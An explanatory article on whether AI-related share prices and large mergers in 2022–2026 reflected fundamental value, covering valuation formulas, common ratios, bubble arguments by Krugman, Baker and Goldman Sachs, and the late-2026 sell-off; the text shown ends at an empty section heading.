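# AI and stock market valuations: whether share prices and large mergers reflect underlying value

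## How share prices relate to value, and how AI came to dominate the stock market

Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, a small group of companies tied to artificial intelligence (AI) has accounted for most of the rise in US share prices. By October 2026, AI-related companies made up almost half the value of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. Their share prices then fell sharply. Investors and economists disagree about whether the earlier prices matched the profits that AI can bring. They have the same disagreement about takeovers, such as the rocket company SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a maker of coding tools, which SpaceX paid for with its own shares. Both disputes depend on what a share is worth apart from its price on a given day.

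### A share as a claim on future cash

A share is a claim on part of the cash that a company will pay its owners through dividends or share buybacks. A dollar expected next year is worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar could earn a return in the meantime and next year's may never arrive. Investors therefore discount each future payment. If they require a yearly return of r, called the discount rate, a payment due in one year is worth its amount divided by (1 + r) today, and a payment due in two years is worth its amount divided by (1 + r)². The sum of all these discounted payments is the share's fundamental value.

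Suppose the company pays D next year and the payment then grows at a constant rate g for ever. The value P is

P = D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

Each term equals the one before it times (1 + g)/(1 + r). As long as g is smaller than r, the terms shrink and the endless sum has a finite total:

P = D/(r − g)

If the payment D is $1, the discount rate r is 8% and the payment grows by 5% a year, the share is worth 1/0.03, or about $33. If the payment grows by 6%, the share is worth 1/0.02, or $50. One percentage point of long-run growth, which nobody can measure in advance, raises the value by half. With growth at 5%, raising r from 8% to 9% cuts the value from about $33 to $25. The Associated Press, in *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), similarly described interest rates and company profits as the two big levers on share prices.

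Most of the value comes from payments far in the future. In the 5% case, the first ten years of payments account for only about $8 of the $33. A strong or weak quarter therefore matters mainly because it changes what buyers expect in later decades.

The simple formula does not fit a company whose profits are growing by 25% a year, because g would exceed r and no company can outgrow the economy forever. Analysts usually split such a company's future into a fast stage and a slow one. If D is still $1 and r is still 8%, and the payment grows by 25% a year through year five and by 5% a year after that, the share is worth about $64. If the fast stage lasts through year ten instead, the share is worth about $140. Two investors could therefore agree on the company's present sales and its next five years, and still disagree by a factor of two about its price.

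### What the common ratios measure

Nobody can observe g, so investors compare prices with things they can observe. The price-earnings ratio is the share price divided by yearly profit per share. The past ratio uses profit from the last twelve months, and the forward ratio uses a forecast for the next year. For a company that pays out all its profit, the forward ratio is 1/(r − g), so the two shares in the example have ratios of 33 and 50. A ratio of 50 can come from overpricing, good growth prospects or a low discount rate, and investors cannot tell which from the ratio alone.

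The ratio of share price to past profit leaves out growth. *Is the AI boom a bubble waiting to pop?* (Ren and Reinicke, 2026) reports that shares in the network equipment maker Cisco Systems cost more than 200 times the previous year's profit at one point in 2000, while shares in the AI chip company Nvidia cost less than 50 times at the start of 2026. Nvidia's lower ratio is reassuring only if its profits last.

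The forward ratio accounts for one year of growth, but it is only as reliable as the profit forecast it uses. Goldman Sachs' *Are US Stock Market Valuations Outpacing Fundamentals?* (2026), published in July, found that forward ratios for US shares had not risen that year even though prices had, because profit forecasts had risen too. The bank's Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang distinguish a "valuation bubble", in which prices rise faster than profits, from an "earnings bubble", in which investors pay an ordinary multiple of profits that will not last. In an earnings bubble, the forward ratio can look normal until profits fall.

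The economist Robert Shiller devised the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio because profits rise and fall with the economy. It divides the share price by average inflation-adjusted profit over the past ten years, so that one boom year cannot make shares look cheap. In January 2026, Ren and Reinicke reported, this ratio for the S&P 500 was higher than at any time except the early 2000s. But the ten-year average lags behind when profits grow quickly. If a company's real profit has grown by 15% a year for a decade, the average is only about 58% of the latest year's profit, and a share priced at 25 times current profit has an adjusted ratio of 43. Part of a high ratio may therefore reflect growth that has already happened. The ratio cannot show whether that growth was itself a passing boom, which is the point in dispute.

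The market value to GDP ratio, also called the Buffett indicator after the investor Warren Buffett, divides the total value of a country's shares by its yearly output. It doesn't use profit figures, so it is hard to distort through accounting. But US companies earn much of their profit abroad, while GDP counts only production at home. The ratio also ignores interest rates and the share of output that goes to profit. If it counts only publicly traded shares, it jumps when a large private company goes public, as SpaceX and Anthropic did in 2026, even though the listing itself changes neither the company nor the economy that day.

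### What counts as a bubble

A bubble is a period in which prices are well above fundamental value, usually because buyers expect to resell at a higher price. Someone who thinks a share is worth $33 may still pay $50 for it if they expect to sell it for $60 next year. This works as long as enough people share the expectation, and fails once new buyers stop coming.

In a few cases, anyone can compare a share's price with its value. Around 1989, shares in the Spain Fund, an investment company that held Spanish shares, traded near $35 when its holdings were worth about $12 per fund share. Both numbers were public, and such premiums disappeared within months. Nvidia and Anthropic have no comparable figure for fundamental value, because that value depends on cash they have not yet earned. Any claim that their shares are or aren't in a bubble therefore contains a forecast.

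A high price therefore does not by itself show that a share is overvalued. For a given D, any price can be right for some r and g, so the argument has to be about whether those values are believable. Dario Perkins, an economist at TS Lombard whom Ren and Reinicke quote, makes the related point that bubbles are much harder to spot at the time because people are still arguing about the fundamentals. Michael Hartnett of Bank of America looked at ten share bubbles since 1900 and found that they lasted a little over two and a half years on average, with a gain of 244% from trough to peak. The gains from the end of 2022 to January 2026 were smaller, at 79% for the S&P 500 and 130% for the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the technology-heavy Nasdaq exchange. But a sample made up only of bubbles leaves out the steep rises that held, so it cannot show how often a steep rise turns out to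 be a bubble.

A later fall in a share's price is weaker evidence that it was overpriced than it may seem. If buyers of the $50 share in the earlier example learn something that lowers their estimate of growth from 6% to 5%, the price drops by a third, but both prices may have been sensible given what people knew at the time. A price that holds up is also weak evidence that the share is fairly valued, because an overpriced share can stay overpriced for years.

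Evidence that AI works does not show that AI shares are worth their price. Railroads transformed the US economy, and they made up 63% of US stock market value in 1900, compared with 37% for technology at the end of 2024, according to Paul Marsh of London Business School. Brian Levitt, a strategist at the fund manager Invesco, notes in the same article that builders of railroads and the internet built more than the economy could use in the short run, though both technologies did arrive. Shareholders receive only the part of a technology's benefit that competition leaves them as profit, and customers may get the rest. AI could therefore be as useful as its makers hope while people who bought AI shares at the top lose money.

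### AI shares from 2022 to 2026

Shares in chip companies rose first. Developers train and run AI models on large numbers of specialized processors, most of which Nvidia designs. Nvidia's market value (its share price times its number of shares) passed $1 trillion in 2023, $4 trillion in July 2025 and $5 trillion that October. Shares in the cloud companies, which own data centers and rent out computing power, also rose. One interruption came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that matched rivals built at far greater expense, and Nvidia lost 17% of its value, about $600 billion, in a day. It won back part of the loss the next day.

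The S&P 500 weights each company by market value. As AI shares climbed, they took up more of the index, so people who held index funds came to own more of them without choosing to. According to Ren and Reinicke, the ten largest companies made up roughly 40% of the index in January 2026. In June, The Business Times' *US tech stocks' market dominance presents new risks* (2026) put the technology sector's share well above its level in the dot-com bubble, the boom in internet shares that ended in 2000. In October, the market analyst Bianco (2026) gave the highest figure in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, finding that 41 AI-related companies accounted for 48.68% of the index.

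That last figure depends on which companies are counted as AI companies. Bianco used a list by Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan, which includes eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment alongside 29 companies directly involved in AI. Bianco concedes that no such list is perfect. Counting whole companies also overstates the AI portion, since the largest cloud companies have big businesses that owe little to AI. Goldman Sachs gave the same caution about its own estimate that AI-related companies had gained about $27 trillion in value between November 2022 and July 2026, up from about $19 trillion seven months earlier. Even in a narrower count, a Bloomberg analysis summarized by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026), ten companies, all tied to AI, supplied more than half of the nearly $32 trillion that the S&P 500 added from ChatGPT's release to November 3, 2026.

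At first the big cloud companies paid for AI data centers mostly with cash from their existing businesses. But in September 2025 Oracle, a software company that had started renting out computing power for AI, borrowed $18 billion by selling bonds, and its shares fell 5.6% the next day. In January 2026 analysts expected Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Meta to spend about $440 billion over the following year on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips (capital expenditure). By the autumn, Bloomberg estimated that AI-related spending by the six largest cloud companies would exceed $850 billion in 2026, up 83% from 2025.

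Even those companies could not cover sums of that size alone. According to 凤凰网's summary, technology companies had issued $296 billion of investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively safe, by October 12. Nine US bond sales by technology giants that year reached at least $25 billion each. Riskier builders borrowed as well, and technology's share of new high-yield ("junk") bonds reached a record 19.7%. Using debt instead of cash matters to shareholders because lenders have first claim on a company's cash. If a data center earns less than its owner planned, the shortfall reduces D before it affects interest payments.

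Two very large companies joined the stock market in 2026 through initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the general public. SpaceX, which also has an AI business, began trading on June 12. CBS News' *SpaceX shares soar following record-breaking $75 billion IPO* reported that it sold shares at $135 and that they opened at $150. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, followed on November 19, selling 980 million shares at $83 each for just over $81 billion. According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), its shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17 that day, which suggests that buyers' estimates of their value were not firm. The shares fell about 9% the next day. Neither company was in the S&P 500 at that point, so the index figures above exclude both.

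By then the whole market had begun to fall. On October 6 the S&P 500 closed at a record 7,818.93 and the Nasdaq Composite at 27,599.79, also a record at the time, with Nvidia worth close to $6 trillion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). The first large drop of the autumn came on November 5, when the Associated Press published *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). By November 19 Nvidia was worth about $3.6 trillion. On November 20 the S&P 500 closed at 6,918.45, 11.5% below its record, and the Nasdaq Composite had lost all its gains for the year, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*.

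Share prices then partly recovered before slipping again. The latest closing levels, for December 4, were 7,297.07 for the S&P 500 and 24,186.78 for the Nasdaq Composite (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026). These were 6.7% and 12.4% below their October 6 closes.

Wall Street calls a fall of 10% from a high a correction and a fall of at least 20% a bear market. Corrections are common. Lichtenberg cites a study in which the broker E*Trade counted 14 between 1983 and March 2025, five of which became bear markets. A small change in the formula's inputs is enough to produce one. If r − g rises from 3% to 3.4%, the price falls by about as much as the S&P 500 did between October 6 and November 20.

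Reports at the time attributed the drop in share prices to borrowing costs, political opposition to data centers and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, among other things. Professionals disagreed about what it meant. In ABC News' *A 10% drop for the stock market is unnerving* (2026), David Trainer of the research firm New Constructs said "the bubble is popping", while the analyst Dan Ives described the selling as panic rather than a sign of worse to come.

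Such remarks reflect four views of what AI shares were worth before the fall. Some investors and economists think prices were far higher than AI's likely profits could justify. Others reply that profits rose along with prices, and that the leading companies were earning enough to justify what buyers paid. A third group accepts that prices looked reasonable relative to current profits but thinks the building boom had temporarily inflated those profits. The fourth view is that high prices can be fair even if AI will probably disappoint shareholders, because a small chance of enormous gains is worth a great deal today.

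## The view that AI shares were priced far above their value

The economist Paul Krugman made a case for overpricing in *Pop! Goes the Bubble* (Krugman, 2026), published on November 23, 2026, when the S&P 500 had already lost more than a tenth of its value. He thinks forecasts of AI companies' revenue are necessary but very uncertain, and he doubts that he understands the technology or the markets well enough to make one. He instead starts from the ratio of market value to GDP, which needs no forecast, and asks what would have to be true for that ratio to be reasonable.

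### Krugman's argument

Krugman estimates that the ratio on September 30, just before the fall, was well above its level at the peak of the dot-com bubble. The ratio covers all US shares, but Krugman uses it to judge the pricing of AI shares because AI-related companies made up so much of the market and caused most of the ratio's rise in recent years.

Krugman considers two developments that could justify such a high ratio. AI might make the economy grow much faster, in which case today's share prices would be ordinary relative to future GDP. Or AI might shift income from workers to owners of capital, so companies keep more of each dollar of output as profit. Productivity growth is only slightly above its 20-year average, but he allows that the payoff may still be coming. Workers' share of national income has already fallen, and he expects AI to push it down further because the technology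 needs so much capital.

The valuation formula gives a sense of how large these changes would have to be. Suppose companies pay their shareholders a fraction s of GDP next year, and those payments then grow at rate g. With a discount rate of r, the market's total value M divided by GDP Y is

M/Y = s/(r − g)

If s is 6%, r is 8% and g is 5%, the ratio is 200%. It rises to 240%, about its level in mid-2026, if s rises to 7.2% or g rises permanently to 5.5%. If g rises to 5.5% for only ten years and then returns to 5%, the ratio reaches only about 208%. A ten-year rise in growth would justify 240% only if payments grew by about 7.5% a year during that time. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show why Krugman's remark about productivity matters. Buyers were counting on a lasting change or a very large one, and the productivity figures don't yet show either.

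Even if profits do rise rapidly, Krugman argues, shares in the leading AI companies are worth their price only if those companies collect the profits. He doubts that they will, because they face growing competition, for example from Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He writes that investors valued the big AI and cloud companies as future Microsofts, but that these companies may turn out to be more like WorldCom, the telecom company that went bankrupt when the dot-com boom ended.

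Whether AI shares are overpriced depends more on who gains from AI than on the ratio of total stock market value to GDP. If AI raises profits at the banks and retailers that use it, but competition leaves little for its developers, a ratio of 240% could be justified even though AI shares were badly overpriced. If most of the benefit goes to consumers through lower prices, the whole market is overpriced too. Nobody can tell from the ratio which case applies.

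Krugman says he is "not quite as confident in my bubble verdict" as he was about the housing bubble some 20 years ago, because AI is radically new and historical patterns may not apply, though he thinks they probably will. His own record is also a reason for caution. In 1998 he predicted that the internet would affect the economy no more than the fax machine had, as the financial historian Edward Chancellor recalls in *Valuing AI* (2026), an essay written with the investor Jeremy Grantham. But underestimating AI in the same way would do less damage to his argument, because its last step assumes that AI pays off handsomely for somebody.

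### Baker's arithmetic of cheap AI

Krugman credits Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, with the clearest account of the competition problem. Baker (2026) argues in *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* that OpenAI and Anthropic need more than $1 trillion in yearly revenue to be profitable, and that they can't plausibly get it because AI is cheap.

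Developers charge by the token, a unit of text equal to about three-quarters of a word. A million tokens are enough for roughly 75 papers of 20 pages each. The most advanced US models cost up to $40 per million tokens of output. A small model from the Chinese company Alibaba costs 47 cents, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell small models for about 50 cents. At 50 cents per million, $500 billion of annual revenue would require selling a billion billion tokens a year, enough for about 75 trillion papers. Baker thinks that demand on that scale is implausible, and that few customers will pay $40 when they can get something good enough for about 1% of the price.

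The multiplication is right, but student papers are a poor measure because AI agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing software, process large amounts of text that no person reads. The result also depends on the average price. If developers sold one token in ten at $40 and the rest at 50 cents, the average would be $4.45, and earning $500 billion would take only about a ninth as many tokens as selling them all at 50 cents. The argument therefore depends mainly on how many customers need the best models. Baker writes that "almost no one has any use for these frontier models", but he gives no usage data, and he took his price ranges from Google's Gemini chatbot.

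In an earlier column, Baker applied similar reasoning to Nvidia. If buyers wanted a return of 15% or 20% a year to compensate them for the risk, Nvidia's profits would have to reach 25% or 30% of all corporate profits in 2036 to justify its share price. The calculation depends on that assumed return, and a lower one would require a smaller share of profits.

### Warnings from before the fall

Krugman's essay and Baker's token arithmetic, published on November 20, came after prices had dropped, but Baker had been warning of a bubble for months. In *The AI Bubble Monitor*, Baker (2026) began a weekly record of AI share prices in June and said that nobody could know when the bubble would collapse. On November 2, three days before the first large drop of the autumn, Baker (2026) estimated in *After the AI Bubble Crashes* that a return to the average historical price-earnings ratio would wipe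 out about half of the US stock market's value, which he put at about $80 trillion.

Some professional investors had reached the same conclusion earlier. In the January 28 essay, Grantham, of the fund manager GMO, wrote that US shares had been in a bubble for a long time. GMO defines a bubble as an inflation-adjusted price two standard deviations (a measure of normal variation) above its long-term trend. The firm studied more than 300 such episodes and found that prices in large developed stock markets had fallen back to the trend in every case except, so far, the US peak of December 2021. The S&P 500 fell 25% in 2022, but excitement over ChatGPT then cut the decline short. Chancellor expected most investors to suffer very large losses "at some stage in the future". Grantham added that the usual signs of a market top, such as a collapse of the most speculative shares, had not yet appeared.

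The research firm Capital Economics came closer on timing. In CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?*, published on September 14, its adviser John Higgins saw "plenty of signs" of a late-stage bubble. The firm's best guess was that the bubble would begin to burst in 2027. The S&P 500 set its record three weeks after the article was published.

These dates show that the warnings about prices came before the fall. They are weaker evidence that the warnings were correct, because anyone who repeats a warning for long enough will eventually see prices fall. GMO did have one striking success in January 2000, when it forecast that the S&P 500 would lose 1.9% a year after inflation over the next decade. The actual loss was 3.5% a year. The 2026 fall may also have had causes other than investors recognizing a bubble. *The AI Bubble* (Baker, 2026) lists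 possible legal trouble over chip sales to China among the factors in Nvidia's drop.

### Price levels compared with 1929 and 2000

Peck (2026), in *The Buffett indicator is flashing a massive warning*, calculated a market value to GDP ratio of 238.4% for the second quarter of 2026, the highest in a series beginning in 1997. The previous peak was 209.3%, at the end of 2021. Current Market Valuation's *Buffett Indicator Shows Stock Market is Strongly Overvalued* put the ratio at 244% on June 30, using somewhat different data. Leger (2026), in *Shiller CAPE Ratio*, gives a cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio of 40.3, based on September data.

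Other analysts count different sets of companies or measure output differently. David Kelly of JPMorgan Asset Management includes companies not listed on a stock exchange (cited in Lichtenberg, *Over 400% of GDP*, 2026). The economist J.W. Mason leaves out financial companies and uses a smoothed measure of GDP (*Profits, Payouts and Equity Prices, Part 1*). The forecaster David Levy divides the value of US companies by what the corporate sector produces (Haver Analytics, *Never Have Investors Paid So Much for So Little Corporate Output*, 2026).

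| Measure | Before the 1929 crash | Dot-com peak | Latest reading before the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (Grantham; Leger) | 32.6 | 43.5 to 44.2 | 40.3 (September 2026) |
| Listed shares to GDP (Peck) | no figure | below 209% | 238% (second quarter of 2026) |
| All corporate shares to GDP (Lichtenberg) | no figure | 204% | over 400% (August 2026) |
| Nonfinancial corporate shares to GDP (Mason) | no figure | 160% | 230% (first quarter of 2026) |
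| Corporate shares to corporate output (Haver Analytics) | no figure | 302% | 454% (fourth quarter of 2025) |

Mason's and Levy's series start in 1947, so only the cyclically adjusted ratio allows a comparison with 1929. By that measure, US shares were about a quarter more expensive than just before the 1929 crash and slightly less expensive than at the dot-com peak. Every ratio based on output was well above its dot-com level. Even if the two headline readings fell by 6.7%, as the S&P 500 did between October 6 and December 4, they would still be about 222% and 38.

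High valuations are a poor guide to when prices will fall. Buffett wrote in 2001 that investors are "playing with fire" when market value approaches 200% of GDP, yet the ratio passed that level in 2021 and was higher still five years later. Leger finds that the cyclically adjusted ratio predicts returns poorly over the next one to five years and is more useful over longer periods. Leger's model predicts returns of 1.3% a year before inflation over the next 16 years, or about 23% in total. Overpriced shares can therefore produce poor returns for many years without a crash.

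### Foreign earnings and interest rates

To allow for the profits that US companies earn abroad, Peck cites an estimate that compares the S&P 500 with world GDP. That ratio is much lower, at about 60%, but it is also a record. Levy tests the effect of foreign profits more directly in the Haver Analytics article. The ratio of US companies' total profits to profits made inside the United States rose by nearly 25% between 1950 and 2000, and more than half of that gain has since reversed. Foreign earnings can therefore explain a little of the rise since the 1950s, but they make the rise since 2000 harder to explain. Levy's figures are somewhat uncertain because the Federal Reserve stopped publishing one of the underlying series in 2014 over doubts about its accuracy, and Haver has estimated the recent values.

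Low interest rates can also justify a high ratio, as Buffett argued in 2017, when he stayed optimistic about shares. That argument is weaker for 2026. Levy's ratio of share values to corporate output peaked at 327% just before the pandemic, after a decade of mostly near-zero interest rates. He estimated that the ratio was 485% to 490% in the second quarter of 2026, when rates were far above zero and markets expected them to rise.

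Chancellor concedes that interest rates remain low compared with growth and inflation, so they may still help explain why shares cost more than they did in earlier generations, but they do not explain why the ratio climbed after 2021. The discount rate also includes the extra return investors require for bearing risk, which nobody can observe directly. If investors had come to accept a smaller extra return, prices would have risen without any change in interest rates, and critics of the valuations could call that complacency while defenders called it good sense.

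### Expensive shares outside technology

Landoni and Wang's findings in *Is the stock market really in an "AI bubble"?* cast doubt on Krugman's use of the whole market as a stand-in for AI shares. They put the S&P 500 at 20 to 25 times profits and reported that the index without the largest technology companies traded at even more extreme multiples. They found similar patterns in other countries' markets and concluded that enthusiasm for AI could not be the only cause of high prices.

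Baker's *Will Gravity Pull Down the AI Bubble?* describes how the dot-com bubble spread well beyond internet companies. Ford's share price more than tripled between 1996 and its peak in 2000, then fell by more than 70%. High prices elsewhere are therefore compatible with a bubble. But if shares with little connection to AI were just as expensive, a record ratio for the whole market cannot show that AI shares in particular were overpriced. That claim has to rest on the likely profits of AI companies themselves.

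### Higher profits

The strongest objection to the comparison with 2000 is that companies now keep far more of what they produce as profit. After-tax profits were less than 5% of nonfinancial corporate output at the height of the dot-com boom and are about 15% now, according to Mason. Corporate output is roughly half of GDP. Combined with the ratios in the table, these figures imply that buyers paid more than $60 for each dollar of yearly profit in 2000 and about $31 in early 2026. The cyclically adjusted ratio shows a much smaller gap between the two dates, partly because its ten-year average lags behind current profits.

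Mason also broke the rise in share values into three parts. In early 2026, the value of nonfinancial corporate shares relative to GDP was nearly three times its postwar average. Higher profits multiplied the value by about 1.7, larger payouts from those profits by 1.2, and a higher price for each dollar paid out by 1.4. Most of the increase over the long run came from money that shareholders received.

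Those who see a bubble reply that the profits may not last. In *The 2026 Stock Market Bubble*, O'Shea argues that buyers were as optimistic about future profit growth as they had been in 2000, even though profits had already climbed from about 8.5% to 13% of GDP. Levy makes the same point about margins. If profits fell back from 15% of corporate output to the 10% that Mason records for the 1960s, the early 2026 price would be $46 per dollar of profit instead of $31.

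Mason's figures for the past 20 years also support the critics' view. The big increases in profits and payouts mostly came earlier, and almost all the recent variation in share values came from changes in the price investors paid for each dollar of payouts. Relative to GDP, companies' net payments to shareholders were about the same in early 2026 as a decade earlier, while their shares were worth 60% more. Mason finds it hard not to conclude that shares were either too cheap in the mid-2010s or too expensive in 2026.

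## The view that rising profits justify the prices

People who defend the prices of AI shares compare them with expected profits. On November 5, 2026, after the first large drop of the autumn, the S&P 500 traded at 17.7 times the profit that analysts forecast for the next 12 months. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026) compares this with a ten-year average of 19.1. The cyclically adjusted ratio, which uses average profits over the past ten years and so lags when profits grow fast, was about 40 in September. Defenders think valuations should be based on the new, higher profits.

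The view predates those profits. Oppenheimer, Bell and Jaisson (2023) argued for it at Goldman Sachs in *Why AI is not a Bubble*, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Three years later, the market strategist Ed Yardeni (2026) observed in *Tech Is Top Dog Again As Investors Conclude It Is Cheap* that analysts were raising their profit forecasts faster than share prices were rising. He argued that shares had therefore become cheaper, provided the forecasts were right.

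### Splitting price gains into profits and ratios

A share price equals profit per share times the price-earnings ratio. If profit grows by a fraction e and the ratio changes by a fraction m, the price changes by

(1 + e)(1 + m) − 1 = e + m + em

When both changes are small, the last term hardly matters, and price growth is roughly profit growth plus the change in the ratio. The changes in 2026 were too large for that approximation. EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026) cites Yardeni Research figures showing that, in the year to October 21, forecast profits rose 31% and the forward ratio, the price paid for each dollar of expected profit, fell 13.5%. Adding the two changes gives 17.5%, but multiplying 1.31 by 0.865 gives 1.133, which matches the index's actual gain of 13.3%.

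Profits outpaced share prices most among chip companies. Carlson (2026), in *Earnings & Expectations*, cites figures showing that these companies' profits had risen nearly 200% by the end of October, while their shares had gained just over 40%. Their price-to-earnings ratio must therefore have fallen by about half.

Sales can serve as a proxy for Nvidia's profit. The company's market value passed $5 trillion in October 2025 and was close to $6 trillion on October 6, 2026, up about a fifth. EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Information Technology Sector Trades at Valuation Discount* (2026) puts its data center sales at $89 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2026, up 117% in a year. Nvidia's market value per dollar of data center sales therefore fell by about 45%. If its profit margin narrowed over the year, its price-earnings ratio fell by less.

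| Shares | Period | Price | Profit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (EconoTimes) | Start of 2026 to October 21 | +13% | +31% (forecast) | −14% |
| S&P 500 (24/7 Wall St.) | Start of 2026 to November 5 | +7% | +34% (forecast) | −20% |
| Chip companies (Carlson) | Start of 2026 to October 30 | +40% | +200% | −53% |
| Nvidia (EconoTimes for sales) | October 2025 to October 6, 2026 | +20% | +117% (data center sales) | −45% |

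The whole technology sector followed the same pattern. Its forward ratio was 32 at the market's high in October 2025, according to Truist Wealth figures in 金融界's *科技股估值9年来首次比大盘“便宜”，多家华尔街机构同步给出加仓判断，是调整而非终结？* (2026). By November 5, 2026 it was 17.1, a drop of 47%, and technology shares were cheaper than the S&P 500 on this measure for the first time since 2017. If profit forecasts had not changed, share prices would have had to fall by almost half to produce that drop. The selling in November explains only part of the drop. O’Mahony (2026), in *The bigger risk may be an earnings bubble*, described the sector's ratios as falling while prices were still rising in September. The sector excludes Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which the index's compilers place in other sectors.

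Prices then fell further, and by November 20 the S&P 500 was up only 1.0% for the year (Yardeni, 2026, *US SECTORS CALL*). If forecasts were still 34% higher than in January, the forward ratio had dropped by about a quarter since the start of the year.

Part of that 34% arose because the forecast period moved forward. A forward ratio uses the next 12 months of profit, so by November most of the forecast was for 2027. Carlson reports that in January analysts expected the S&P 500 companies to earn a little more than $310 per unit of the index in 2026, and by late October nearly 20% more, or about $370. MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026) gives their forecast for 2027 as $427.70. More than half of the rise in forecast profits therefore came from higher estimates for 2026, which was almost over, and the rest depended on profits being higher still in 2027.

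Some AI-related shares did rise because buyers paid more for the same business. In *The big question for 2026* (Jones, 2026), Ben James of the fund manager Baillie Gifford looks at the 100 companies in the index whose valuations had risen most since May 2023. More than 30 of them supplied data centers with products such as power, storage and cooling, and their price-to-sales ratios had risen by about 130% on average, compared with 18% for the rest of the index. James chose these companies because their ratios had soared, so they don't represent all suppliers. But they do show that the sector average hides cases in which profits were not the main reason share prices rose.

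### Goldman Sachs' estimate of what AI could be worth

A forward ratio covers one year of profit. In July 2026 Goldman Sachs compared the rise in AI-related shares with all the future profit that AI might bring to US companies. AI-related companies had gained about $27 trillion in market value since November 2022, while the bank's main estimate of the present value of that profit was about $9 trillion.

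That estimate updates one that Joseph Briggs and colleagues at the bank published in October 2025. They arrived at $8 trillion, with a plausible range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion, as Fortune (2025) reported. The calculation has three steps:

1. AI adds 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for ten years, which leaves the economy about 15% larger than it would have been.
2. Profits keep their usual share of the economy and AI does not permanently displace workers, so profits also end up about 15% higher. Zhao (2025), in *Is the market overestimating AI?*, sets out these conditions.
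3. The economists discount the extra profits, which build up gradually, to a value today.

Goldman's Wilson and Chang first made the comparison with share prices in November 2025. By then, AI-related companies had gained $19 trillion, the top of the range. Chip companies and private AI developers alone had gained more than the $8 trillion baseline, according to *Goldman says the stock market has already priced in the AI boom* (Lichtenberg, 2025). Over the next seven months, the market gain grew by $8 trillion and the baseline by about $1 trillion.

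Comparing $27 trillion with $9 trillion overstates the gap, because the large cloud companies have other businesses that also grew. Measuring from November 2022 also overstates it, because share prices had fallen that year and some of the later gain was a recovery. 赵's *高盛再谈AI热潮现状* gives two narrower figures from the Goldman Sachs research note. Companies that depend most directly on AI gained about $14 trillion. Adding a quarter of the gains of the other AI-related companies brings the total to about $17 trillion. Both figures are above the baseline but inside the range from 2025.

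For AI to close the gap by itself, a $14 trillion gain would require about 2.1 extra percentage points of productivity growth a year for a decade, the $17 trillion figure about 2.5 and the full $27 trillion about 3.8. These estimates assume that the value of the extra profits grows in line with their long-run size. The first two growth rates are optimistic but conceivable.

These sums still overstate the case for AI shares, because the $9 trillion is the gain for all US companies, including the banks and retailers that only use AI. If AI-related companies received half of it, they would gain $4.5 trillion, and even the $14 trillion gain would be three times too large. The result therefore depends most on the share of the profits that goes to AI companies. Wilson and Chang likewise conclude that the most credible case for the prices is that these companies keep an unusually large part of what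 AI adds to the economy. 赵 describes one combination that would come closer to covering the gain, in which US companies take half of the world's AI revenue, owners of capital get much more of the benefit than usual, adoption is faster and the discount rate is lower.

The November 2025 analysis gave a reason why investors might overestimate that share. When a cloud company buys chips, its cost is the chip company's revenue. An investor can make a reasonable case for high profits at the chip designer, the cloud company or the model developer, but the three cannot all keep the same dollar. Share prices that look reasonable for each company can therefore require more total profit than the industry will ever earn.

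On these numbers, AI share prices in mid-2026 could be defended but were well above Goldman's central estimate. Wilson and Chang write that closing the gap "needs increasingly optimistic assumptions". AI spending looks easier to justify than share prices, because Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) forecasts that total investment since 2022 will reach only $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026.

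### Company finances in 2000 and 2026

The leading technology companies were much cheaper relative to their profits in 2026 than their counterparts had been in 2000. In January, Jones put the average price-earnings ratio of the largest at 26, compared with 60 to 70 for the Nasdaq in March 2000. Nvidia's ratio was 44, whereas Cisco's had reached about 135, according to Jones, or more than 200, according to Ren and Reinicke.

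The difference matters because a company can grow into a high ratio if its profits rise fast enough. If profits grow by 25% a year and the share price stays the same, a ratio of 44 falls to 20 in about three and a half years. A ratio of 135 takes more than eight and a half years to reach 20, and few companies sustain that growth rate for so long.

Today's giants also keep more of their revenue as profit. David Aujla of Invesco, whom Jones quotes, puts their average net profit margin at around 30%, nearly twice that of dot-com companies. Ren and Reinicke add that today's giants have less debt relative to earnings than companies such as WorldCom had.

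The evidence on cash and debt weakened during 2026. In January, all of the five largest cloud companies except Oracle could pay for all their planned data centers from their own cash. By June their free cash flow, the cash left after investment, had fallen markedly, according to 赵, and by October technology companies had sold hundreds of billions of dollars of bonds. Smaller companies were more fragile. In the second quarter, CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, spent $640 million on net interest, about a quarter of its $2.6 billion in sales, and lost $626 million.

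Goldman Sachs looked for four economy-wide warning signs seen in the late 1990s: very high investment, shrinking profit margins, rising corporate borrowing needs and a widening current account deficit (roughly, a country's shortfall in trade and investment income). Only the first had clearly appeared by July 2026. Technology investment had passed its 1990s peak as a share of GDP, but margins had risen, and higher profits had largely paid for the extra investment.

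Strong finances make bankruptcy less likely, but a company's shares can still be overpriced. Cisco was profitable in 2000 too, but people who bought its shares at the peak lost most of their money because they had paid too much for those profits.

### The interests of banks and fund managers

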